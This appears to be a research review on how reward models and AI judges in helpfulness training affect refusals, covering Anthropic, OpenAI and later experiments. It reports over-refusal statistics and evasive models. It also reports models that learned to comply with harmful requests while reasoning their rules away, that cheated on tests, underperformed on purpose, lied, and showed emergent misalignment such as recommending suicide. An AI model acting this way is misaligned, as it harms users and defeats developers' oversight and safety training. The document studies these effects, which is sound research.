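A high score here is also weak evidence that a judge discriminates well. Each safety item compares one noncompliant response with three compliant ones, which seems to reward a general preference for declining. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-trained models scored 70% on these items, although they preferred refusals for almost every harmless XSTest request. The helpfulness-trained models scored 11%. A few labels are also over-cautious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an item whose "correct" response declines, on copyright grounds, to write a *Game of Thrones*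 script.

### What a judge's caution does in a loop

In a self-training loop, a judge that favours caution without being told to can slow the decline in refusals, and may even increase refusals of dangerous requests. But the loop's developer has not specified this caution, so it covers whatever harms the judge's own developer trained it to avoid. It may also preserve over-refusals, and it can change when the loop's developer switches to a newer judge. A developer who wants a known standard can use a judge built to score safety.

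Choosing the most cautious judge available may not work well either. In 17 training runs with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, Malik and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. They measured general abilities, not refusals, but the result still gives developers a reason to build the judge from the policy's own family. The same paper found that abilities from a model's later training appear to carry over to a reward model built on it, so the caution of a judge from the policy's family would depend largely on the policy's own caution.

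That dependence is closest in a self-rewarding loop, and a comparison by Lambert and colleagues makes it plausible that the judge's caution would fade there. They tested two versions of Zephyr, an open chat model, that differed only in how their developers had filtered the preference data. As reward models, one scored 74.3% on safety and the other 61.0%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of refusals from the data.

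Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons most important for helpfulness in reward models were also among the most important for harmlessness, compared with 30% for random selections. They then copied the activity of these shared neurons from models trained on one objective into models trained on both. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models tended to push the scores in opposite directions. Further training on helpfulness could therefore overwrite what a judge had learned about harm, although the paper did not test this.

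None of these studies followed one judge's preference for refusals from round to round, so none measured the fading. Pasch leaves the effect on training to future research. Yuan and colleagues retested their judges, as did De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, but neither group retested them on refusals. The judge's caution could instead grow, a risk Pasch also raises. A developer could detect either change by having each round's judge score the same set of refusals and answers. Freezing the judge would prevent both changes but preserve whatever preference the judge started with.

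## How does training on helpfulness alone compare with training on helpfulness and safety?

Between 2022 and 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained language models with and without safety in the reward and compared the results. The models were far weaker than today's, and their helpfulness scores came from human preferences, whereas a newer loop would use an AI judge with a rubric. The experiments are still some of the most direct evidence of how adding safety to the reward changes a model.

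In each comparison, the helpfulness-only model gave more harmful answers than the model trained on helpfulness and safety. During helpfulness-only training, however, Anthropic's model became more harmful while OpenAI's became safer.

### Anthropic's separate datasets

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, in a process known as red-teaming, workers tried to get the model to misbehave, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The first stage produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

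The team then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained only on one set scored far below chance (about 50%) on the other. The helpfulness-only reward model therefore tended to rate the more harmful response higher. Tanwar and Atanasova later found the same pattern in small reward models trained on the public version of this data.

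Larger reward models were better at learning both goals at once. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness data by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The policies behaved as expected from their reward models. Those trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, while those trained on both datasets were very helpful and much less harmful. Apart from the length of training, little kept either kind of policy close to its starting behaviour. The KL penalty had a weight (β) of 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether. In the odds formula, a reward gap of just 0.1 would be a hundred times β.

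### How too much harmlessness produced evasive models

Earlier in the same project, many policies had failed in the opposite way. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

Part of the reason is that refusing is easy to learn. A policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful answer takes skill. The policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the typical range.

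The team's data collection method made this worse. Workers kept the more harmful response at every turn, so the red-teaming conversations became steadily more harmful. Beyond the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, so the model could learn from it what to avoid but not what to do instead. The team wanted a model that would explain its objection and try to talk the user out of the plan, which they compared to a hostage negotiator.

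They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to collect new data in which workers would pick the best response to a harmful request. A safety score that treats every refusal as perfect can evidently make a model much less helpful, even when the reward also includes helpfulness.

### Why two ratings fell in Constitutional AI

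Eight months later, much of the same team replaced the human judgements of harm with an AI's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a helpful-only model, one trained to comply with every request. It answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. For instance, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it first named an app, then revised its answer to advise against the intrusion. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on such revisions.

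The team then trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses. The AI based each comparison on one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, and judged only harm. In a helpfulness-only loop, the AI judges helpfulness instead.

For comparison, the team trained two other models from human feedback, one on helpfulness alone and one on both helpfulness and safety. All the reinforcement learning runs drew on the same pool of nearly 1.3 million prompts, slightly more than half of which were red-teaming prompts. The helpfulness-only run therefore included harmful prompts, but its reward did not measure safety.

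Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and chose between their responses, and the team converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The helpfulness-only model's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because the model became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. The odds formula predicts this change when the reward favours answering. But this model began as a raw text predictor with no training in refusal, so we can't infer from its decline how quickly established refusals would weaken.

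The mixed model's harmlessness rating also fell, probably for a different reason. Its reward model had learned from earlier comparisons that probably favoured evasive answers, so the policy seems to have become increasingly evasive. For the new ratings, the team had told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless responses, so workers marked the model down for being evasive. The new instructions probably also raised the helpfulness-only model's ratings, which would explain why the two models' ratings were closer than in the earlier work.

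A separate measure supports this account. In an earlier project, workers had scored how far they succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful, on a scale from 0 to 4. The team trained a language model to predict that score from a conversation, then used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. By this measure, the helpfulness-only model became more harmful during training, while the mixed model and the models trained with AI judgements became less harmful. The helpfulness-only model's rating thus fell because its answers became more harmful, while the mixed model's probably fell because of the new distaste for evasion. Bai and colleagues warned that workers may apply the scale differently, so the direction of each curve is more trustworthy than its level.

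The models trained with AI judgements were more harmless than either comparison model and almost never evasive. Over-training could still make them harsh or lead them to add stock reassurances to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its verdicts were nearly always close to certain, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% helped. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, so the limit reduced how much any one verdict could change the policy.

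### How OpenAI added rules to a helpfulness reward

With a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", the judge must decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted finer control, including over the style of a refusal. They had seen human annotators fall back on their own habits where the instructions were incomplete. For users at risk of self-harm, some annotators preferred responses that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

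The OpenAI team first wrote a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned every kind of request one of three response types:

- A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal, used for self-harm, acknowledges the user's feelings and still declines to describe methods.
- Compliance is the right response to harmless requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

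The reward then works as follows.

1. The team wrote 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that it apologises, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it contains disallowed content.
2. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The team tuned its instructions on 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.
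3. Rules sort combinations of propositions into classes, from ideal to disallowed. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a judgemental refusal ranks below a plain one but above an answer with disallowed content.
4. A weighted sum of the probabilities of the propositions and classes becomes the rule score, which the team adds to the score from a helpfulness-only reward model.

The total reward is R_total = R_helpfulness + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N, where each φ is one of the probabilities and each w is its weight. This is the rubric sum from Shan and Shao with separate weights for harm. Developers have since tried other ways of combining the two scores, but simple addition makes the trade-off easy to see.

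To set the weights, the team generated four responses to each safety prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. For each pair in which one response should rank higher, the fitting procedure minimised max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)). This loss is zero only when the better response's total reward is at least one point higher.

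The grader was a helpful-only model, which the team chose because it identified disallowed content more precisely. The caution in this reward therefore came from the written rules, not from any safety training of the grader.

### The three-way comparison

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained on helpfulness data alone, one was also trained on human safety data, and one was trained with the rules. The table combines several of their tests. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the team used 790 prompts from it that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe.

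| Measure | Helpfulness only | With human safety data | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildChat prompts: safe answers | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| XSTest: harmless requests not refused | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Human evaluation: safe answers | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Human evaluation: harmless requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |

Training on human safety data nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the resulting model refused about 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation, such as a request to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The rules removed most of the unsafe answers with hardly any extra refusals. General ability was about the same across the three models, which scored between 74.4% and 75.9% on MMLU.

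The size of the safety gap depends on the grader. The WildChat figures in the table come from the same propositions that supplied the training reward. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers as safe, compared with 69.3% under the propositions. Both graders and OpenAI's moderation model ranked the three models in the same order.

The human evaluation makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it was, because 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. The other 70 called for a hard refusal, and the reported margins of error suggest that the safety percentages cover all 353. An unsafe rate of 6.4% would then be about 22 answers. If all of these were responses to the 70 harmful prompts, the model answered nearly a third of those prompts unsafely, similar to its rate on WildChat.

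This also affects the paper's headline score. Mu and colleagues combined safety and non-refusal into an F1 score, a kind of average that drops when either part is low. In the human evaluation, it was 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for human safety data. The helpfulness-only model therefore scored higher than the model trained on human safety data, even though the latter produced no unsafe answers. Applying the same formula to the WildChat and XSTest figures gives 97.7 for the rules, 97.6 for human safety data and 81.7 for helpfulness alone. The rules score highest both times, but their lead over human data depends heavily on which harmless requests are in the test.

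The human-data model was also an imperfect baseline. Its first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team found that too few of the comparisons for harmless requests included a low-ranked refusal. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team added low-ranked refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the corrected model. Some of its remaining caution may come from the same imbalance, so the comparison doesn't show that human safety data must produce over-refusal.

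### What changes when only the reward changes

The three large models differ in more than their rewards. Supervised fine-tuning for the safety-trained models also included examples of good refusals, and their reinforcement learning included unsafe requests. The helpfulness-only model's training included neither. The gap between 69.3% and 96.0% is therefore the combined effect of all these differences.

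A set of runs on a smaller model comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The table below shows results on OpenAI's internal test prompts. Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped for most of these runs, so the table follows the paper's description of the results.

| Starting point and training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
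|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness only, before reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 97.3% | 0% |
| → helpfulness reward, no unsafe prompts | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| → helpfulness reward plus rules, with unsafe prompts | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness and good refusals, before reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| → helpfulness reward, with unsafe prompts | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% |
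| → helpfulness reward plus rules, with unsafe prompts | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

The last two rows use the same starting model and prompts, and differ only in whether the reward includes the rules. Adding the rules raised the share of safe answers by about five percentage points and lowered the share of harmless requests answered by about two points.

The fifth row perhaps best shows what happens to refusals. This model had learned to refuse well, and it then trained on unsafe requests with a reward that covered only helpfulness. Its safety barely changed, and it refused fewer harmless requests, but the share of hard refusals in the ideal style fell from 56.2% to zero.

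Under a helpfulness-only reward, the model did not, on balance, produce more disallowed content, but it lost the refusal style it had been taught. This is plausibly because a longer, more forthcoming refusal earns a higher helpfulness reward than a curt one, as in the worked example with Yuan and colleagues' rubric. Consistent with this, the large helpfulness-only model responded to a question about making a bomb by declining at some length, describing its own role, and offering help with something else. Under OpenAI's rules, this counted as a bad, judgemental refusal.

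The stable safety score makes sense because, on requests that called for a hard refusal, this reward model gave similar scores to ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed answers. When refusing and complying score almost the same, the odds formula predicts almost no change in how often the model refuses. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model, by contrast, tended to favour the more harmful response. Both were trained only on helpfulness comparisons, so knowing that a reward model was trained this way isn't enough to predict how it will score refusals.

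The run was also short: the policy met each safety prompt only once, so the result can't show what repeated rounds would do.

### Why did helpfulness training make a model safer?

The first two rows of the table show that reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone raised the share of safe answers from 71.1% to 84.9%, although the training data contained no unsafe requests. If helpfulness training simply wore down caution, the share should have fallen or stayed level.

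Mu and colleagues guess that their helpfulness data encouraged politeness and that polite models also tend to be safer, but they did not test this. The explanation is more plausible for hate speech, where a courteous manner conflicts with the content, than for criminal advice, since instructions for writing malware can be polite. Separate results for each area of the policy would help test it, because a politeness effect should be strongest for hate speech.

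Another possibility is that training made the model more consistent. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of a model's responses. If the starting model answered most unsafe prompts safely but occasionally gave an unsafe answer, narrowing the range would remove some of the unsafe answers without changing what the model had learned about harm. This is an inference, and the OpenAI experiment can't distinguish it from the politeness explanation.

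Either explanation would involve generalisation from harmless requests to harmful ones, which can evidently improve safety. The result also helps to reconcile the two companies' findings. Anthropic's helpfulness-only run included hundreds of thousands of red-teaming prompts and probably had a reward that favoured harmful compliance, so training could directly push the policy towards complying, whereas OpenAI's run gave the policy no unsafe requests. Anthropic also started from a raw text predictor, and OpenAI from a fine-tuned assistant.

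Training on helpfulness alone made the model safer, but still much less safe than the models whose training included safety. The improvement should give developers little comfort, because about 15% of the smaller model's answers were still unsafe after training, as were about 31% of the large helpfulness-only model's answers on WildChat.

### Where current models stand

Evaluators now routinely report harmful compliance and over-refusal together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December, with results for 56 models. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Unlike OpenAI's F1 score, it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, because it covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

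The index combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, and a new test of whether models still refuse when prompts use common jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score can therefore reflect filters outside the model, so the index is better for predicting what users will encounter than for measuring how training changed the model itself.

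The leading models now resist most single jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards and obtain harmful help, but some models resist them better than others. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 31% on WildChat, because they measure deliberate attacks and the WildChat prompts came from ordinary use. Even at 1.4%, an attacker who made fifty attempts would succeed at least once about half the time if the attempts were independent.

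Older tests of over-refusal have largely stopped distinguishing between models. A Stanford listing that covers 81 models now marks XSTest, the test from Röttger and colleagues, as saturated. OpenAI's 2024 results had already hinted at the test's limits. The model with human safety data refused 4.5% of XSTest's harmless requests but about 15% of the harmless requests in the human evaluation, which combined XSTest requests with real users' prompts that a moderation model had wrongly flagged. If the model refused XSTest requests at the same rate in both tests, it must have refused around 40% of the real prompts.

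## What happens when the judge pays for answers to harmful requests?

In OpenAI's 2024 runs, a helpfulness-only reward model scored refusals and harmful answers about equally, and the share of safe answers barely changed. Newer experiments deliberately reward full answers to harmful requests more than refusals, and refusals then drop sharply. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought its refusals close to 0%. Its scores on capability benchmarks stayed about the same.

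These experiments deliberately reward harmful compliance. A rubric that doesn't mention harm rewards it only if the judge happens to score the harmful answer higher, so we can't infer from these experiments how often such a rubric would have the same effect. They do show how quickly refusals can disappear once the judge scores harmful answers higher, and what else changes in the model during training.

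### A constitution against a reward

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether earlier training in good conduct protects a model from such a reward. The test used gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The model first received a constitution, a short document with five rules. Three are rules a developer might want: avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two are arbitrary preferences, one for six particular cheeses and one for America. The original model had neither preference, so these two rules make it easy to measure how well the model has learned the constitution and how much of it later training removes.

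The model learned the constitution in three stages. It trained first on synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings, and then on answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with access to the constitution, so that it would answer the same way without seeing the constitution. Finally, it went through 60 steps of GRPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its answers against the constitution. By the end, it almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

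Khursheed and colleagues then trained the model with a second reward that worked against the rule on harm. Each harmful request, taken from HarmBench, appeared twice, once in plain words and once in an altered form. The judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.6, awarded up to five points for how completely the response covered the request and up to five for how usable it was. The reward was the total divided by ten, so a flat refusal scores about 0.1 and a complete answer scores 1.

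That reward applied to harmful requests in the altered form. For harmful requests in plain words, the team reversed the sign, so a refusal scored −0.1 and a complete answer scored −1. The model therefore had a reason to comply with altered requests and keep refusing plain ones. Harmful requests made up half of each training batch, and the rest were ordinary chat and harmless borderline requests from OR-Bench.

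The judge was instructed to rate only whether the user got what they had asked for, and to ignore whether anyone should have answered. A rubric that doesn't mention whether to answer includes no such instruction. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is safety-trained, but under these instructions its scores trained the model to comply. A judge's caution is evidently little protection when the judge is instructed to set it aside.

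### How quickly the refusals went

The team tested the models on StrongREJECT's requests, which were not in the training set. Using a separate judging prompt, they counted a request as harmfully answered if the harm rating of the model's responses, averaged over three attempts, was at least 3 out of 5. The table shows results for the altered requests. For the rows marked "constitution", the team scored responses to all prompts except the altered harmful ones by whether they followed the constitution.

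| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution-trained | Helpfulness | 1.4% or less | about 60% | 85–91% |
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Constitution | 8% | 67% | not run |
| Constitution-trained | Constitution | 1.4% or less | 16–32% | about 65% |

Learning the constitution delayed the change but did not prevent it. After 120 steps of the helpfulness reward, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers almost as often as the original.

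The rule against harm contributed little even to the delay. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution with that rule removed. That model started out answering fewer than 1% of the requests harmfully, so something else in the constitution training had lowered the starting rate. After 60 steps it answered 59% of them harmfully, about the same as the models that had the rule.

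That low starting rate may explain most of the delay, because the model can't learn to comply from a group that contains only refusals. If each group has sixteen responses, a model that complies 8% of the time produces at least one harmful answer in about 74% of groups, compared with about 15% for a model that complies 1% of the time.

Measured in odds, they moved further than the original did. The original's odds of answering harmfully rose about fiftyfold in 60 steps, from 8% to 82%, while theirs rose more than a hundredfold, from 1.4% to 60%. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over many requests, and training gets the model to answer some of them much more easily than others. But it gives no sign that the constitution made the model resist the reward.

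Rewarding adherence to the constitution on the other prompts helped more. Those prompts made up three quarters of each batch and included the same harmful requests in plain words. The rate still reached about 65% after 120 steps and was continuing to rise. Replacing the ordinary chat prompts with questions about the constitution did not lower it further. Safety criteria that developers add to a rubric therefore have to apply to the prompts on which the rubric would otherwise reward harm.

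### Where earlier training survived

As the models learned to comply with harmful requests in one form, they kept refusing the same requests when they were worded plainly, and the rate of harmful answers to the plain versions stayed close to zero.

Refusals may weaken even where nobody is training against them. The reward penalized harmful answers to plain requests throughout training, and a side experiment suggests that the model would have refused fewer of those requests without the penalty. The team replaced the altered form with an unrelated cue, placed before the request, that had no effect on the original model. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the cue and to fewer than 1% without it. Midway through training, however, it was also answering up to a third of the requests without the cue, and the penalty presumably then reduced that share.

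This was a single run, and the team always penalized answers to plain harmful requests, so we don't know whether the spread would have lasted without that penalty. It could well persist under a rubric that doesn't mention harm, because such a rubric has no such penalty.

One control is closer to ordinary helpfulness training. The team replaced the altered harmful requests with harmless ones and kept everything else the same, so the model was no longer rewarded for harmful compliance. Harmful answers to the altered requests still rose from 1.4% or less to about 8%, the original model's rate before any of this training. The harmless training therefore only undid roughly what the constitution training had added on these requests, at least in 60 steps. The control doesn't fully match training with a rubric that doesn't mention harm, because plain harmful requests remained in training with their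 penalty, which may have limited the rise.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar pattern with the rule against gaming evaluations. Constitution-trained models learned to cheat in coding environments that rewarded cheating on the tests. But on written tasks unlike those environments, they cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training, so the constitution still had some influence there.

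These results all come from one small model family, with one run of constitution training for each version of the document. Khursheed and colleagues call the reward for harmful answers "very contrived".

### Reasoning that argues the rules away

Because gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning, the team could have another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, label the reasoning before each harmful answer. After 120 steps, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply. For the original model the figure was 34%, and its reasoning often contained no justification.

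Most of the arguments were attempts to narrow the rule. In one example, a request for help with card fraud, the reasoning was that the crime was non-lethal, so the rule about serious harm permitted an answer. In another, it was that the weapon was "just a small weapon", the phrase that gave the paper its title. Others were that the request was hypothetical, or that a disclaimer made the answer acceptable.

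Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to support a conclusion they already favour. Howe and Carroll (2025) reported it earlier in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. When they rewarded a Llama model for harmful answers, its reasoning increasingly explained away a constitution in its prompt. Khursheed and colleagues extend the finding to a constitution the model learned in training.

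Some of the gap between 92% and 34% probably reflects a habit of mentioning rules. The constitution training included examples of reasoning that consulted the constitution, so these models had practised checking it. Before about 86% of their harmful answers, their reasoning described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. But habit can't explain the whole gap, because among the answers with such reasoning, the constitution-trained models narrowed the rule 72% of the time and the original model 25% of the time.

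The judge saw only the request and the final answer, so it did not directly reward any of these arguments. Training plausibly changed the model's decision but left its habit of checking requests in place, so the model still checked but now had to conclude that answering was allowed. The labels can't confirm this because they describe what the reasoning contains, not what caused the answer.

After 60 steps of training, Khursheed and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model of the rules it still recited. Both helped, but most of the damage remained. Putting the constitution into the model's instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers in all twelve runs they tested. Starting the model's reasoning with a sentence that turned to the constitution, rather than a neutral sentence, lowered the rate in eleven of the twelve. The two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 comparisons,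 and the reminder produced the refusal in 524 of those, a net gain of about 11 percentage points in refusals.

The reasons given in the constitution made little difference either. One version stated the rules without explanation, another said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. Models trained on the three versions were about equally harmful and argued their way around the rule about equally often. Each version had only one constitution-training run, so the study could have missed a small effect.

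The visible arguments are at least useful to a developer running a self-training loop. Repeated arguments for exceptions to a safety rule are a warning that the reward is working against the rule, and a monitor could look for them during training. There would have been less warning with the original model, which often went straight to the task.

### What else changes when refusals go

A model that stops refusing may change in other ways. In an earlier paper, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), Khursheed, Sosis and Roger looked for such changes in five existing helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two Qwen models. They then trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train compliance with harmful prompts, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general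 ability.

The simplest training often produced models that complied with harmful requests but did not otherwise behave like consistent helpful-only assistants. When a user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given, the model very often expressed regret and disowned the answer. This makes sense if the reward covers only the first response, since training would then change whether the model complies but leave its disapproval of such answers largely intact.

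The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. This may be partly because newer text predictors, unlike the one behind Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness-only model, pick up a readiness to refuse from their training text, before any assistant training. The team trained several raw text predictors to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, and some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests, even though that training included none.

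The other changes were less predictable. Most of the existing helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions, as if learning not to refuse had also taught them not to contradict. Many also expressed less care. In one test, when a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked an unrelated question, ordinary assistants nearly always offered some sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models only answered the question. A silent rubric could plausibly have the same effect, since unrequested sympathy doesn't add to an answer's coverage or usefulness, but the paper did not test one.

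Some models became misaligned more broadly, showing harmful aims or giving harmful advice when nobody had asked for it. Jinx, one of the Qwen models, suggested crimes to users and said it wanted world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and in those it usually said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help people better.

To check whether fine-tuning alone was responsible, the team ran controls that replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no flagrant misalignment appeared. This is only mildly encouraging for loops without harmful prompts, because the controls used supervised fine-tuning alone, with no judge or repeated rounds.

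The team also prevented many of the side effects by writing a constitution for a well-behaved helpful-only model and adding questions about it to the training. In some runs they also added synthetic documents based on the constitution. The table compares the two approaches.

| Behaviour | After simple compliance training | With a helpful-only constitution as well |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after a harmful answer | Very common | Much less common, and very rare with the synthetic documents |
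| Broader misalignment | Present, and generally growing during training | Reduced |
| Following an instruction to refuse harmful requests | Poor | Improved |
| Supporting users' delusions | Common | Still common |
| Expressed care for the user | Reduced | Still reduced, though an instruction to show empathy partly restored it |
| Deliberate underperformance on a test | No more than in ordinary models | More common with the synthetic documents |

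In the experiment with altered requests, the constitution prohibited what the reward encouraged, and the reward overrode it. In this experiment, both favored compliance, and the constitution limited what else the model learned. The side effects of removing refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on what else is in the training, and a self-training loop with only a helpfulness rubric would lack the guidance that the constitution provided here.

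A year earlier, OpenAI had reported a narrower version of the problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which tested a helpful-only GPT-4o. The model's developers had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer everything. On 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious or unethical behaviour, 7% of its responses counted as misaligned.

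That is a low average, but the failures were severe. In about half of them, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. Nobody had requested this content, so the model was doing more than complying with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found no general misalignment across the prompts and thought these failures had spread from the training to answer everything.

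Further training on harmless data could make this worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on some harmless human-written datasets, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly through the same kinds of failure. Other harmless datasets lowered the score or left it about the same. The researchers did not explain the difference and don't know whether other models behave this way. In a self-training loop, one round could introduce a narrow fault that later rounds enlarge, even if their prompts look entirely innocent.

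Khursheed, Morris and Roger saw milder side effects, with flagrant misalignment at or below 0.5% in all their runs. Rewarding harmful answers made every model misbehave more often on simulated office tasks designed to elicit leaks of secrets or other harm. The rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower in the control with harmless requests, so most of the increase seems to come from rewarding harmful answers. The model also lied more under pressure, though barely more if it had learned the constitution. Their reward kept the model refusing plain harmful requests, which may partly explain why the damage was smaller than in models trained to comply with everything.

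### Does ordinary helpfulness training wear down other values?

The results so far don't settle whether helpfulness training erodes a value that it neither rewards nor punishes. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested this with compassion for animals. It did not measure refusals, but safety is in a similar position when the rubric doesn't mention it, because the model already has that value and the new training doesn't score it.

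The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summaries, brainstorming and answers to questions, and another on 5,000 coding examples. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 30 English questions in which animals' interests were at stake.

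The original model scored 60.2%. After training on coding it scored 65.2%, which is not a statistically significant change, and after helpfulness training it scored 35.7%. One question came from a landowner whose pastures were full of wild horses. Both trained models answered it and listed culling first. The model trained on helpfulness also recommended fencing, and covered permits and a cost per head. Only the model trained on coding mentioned the difficulty of culling humanely, which the landowner had not asked about, and it also described fertility control and rehoming.

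Seawell and colleagues also trained two copies with GRPO, on 1,500 prompts each. The scores fell to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts. The two runs used different reward models, so the gap between them could come from the reward models rather than the subject matter. The fall in both is perhaps more important, since reinforcement learning on coding also halved the score.

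The drop after helpfulness fine-tuning is too large to be chance, but some of it may not be a loss of compassion. The model's score on the benchmark's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%, and two of twenty sampled outputs were partly garbled. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that the helpfulness dataset has known quality problems and that the model may have become worse overall. A result on broader moral reasoning is even less reliable, because on the same 67 English questions the model trained on coding led by 25.5 points in one run and by 2.8 in another.

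Because the study used only two kinds of training data, it also can't show whether helpfulness data is unusually damaging or coding data is unusually harmless. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training competes with moral values for the same internal representations, while coding training doesn't affect them, but they did not look inside the models to check.

The arbitrary preferences in Khursheed and colleagues' constitution are a second test of that explanation, and they fit it badly. In the control that replaced the altered harmful requests with harmless ones, the preference for the listed cheeses stayed at 90% or more, while the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. All the runs that scored responses against the constitution, which includes the preference for America, finished at 52% or below on that preference. Ordinary training on fixing software bugs also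 reduced it, from near 100% to 60% in one model and 77% in another.

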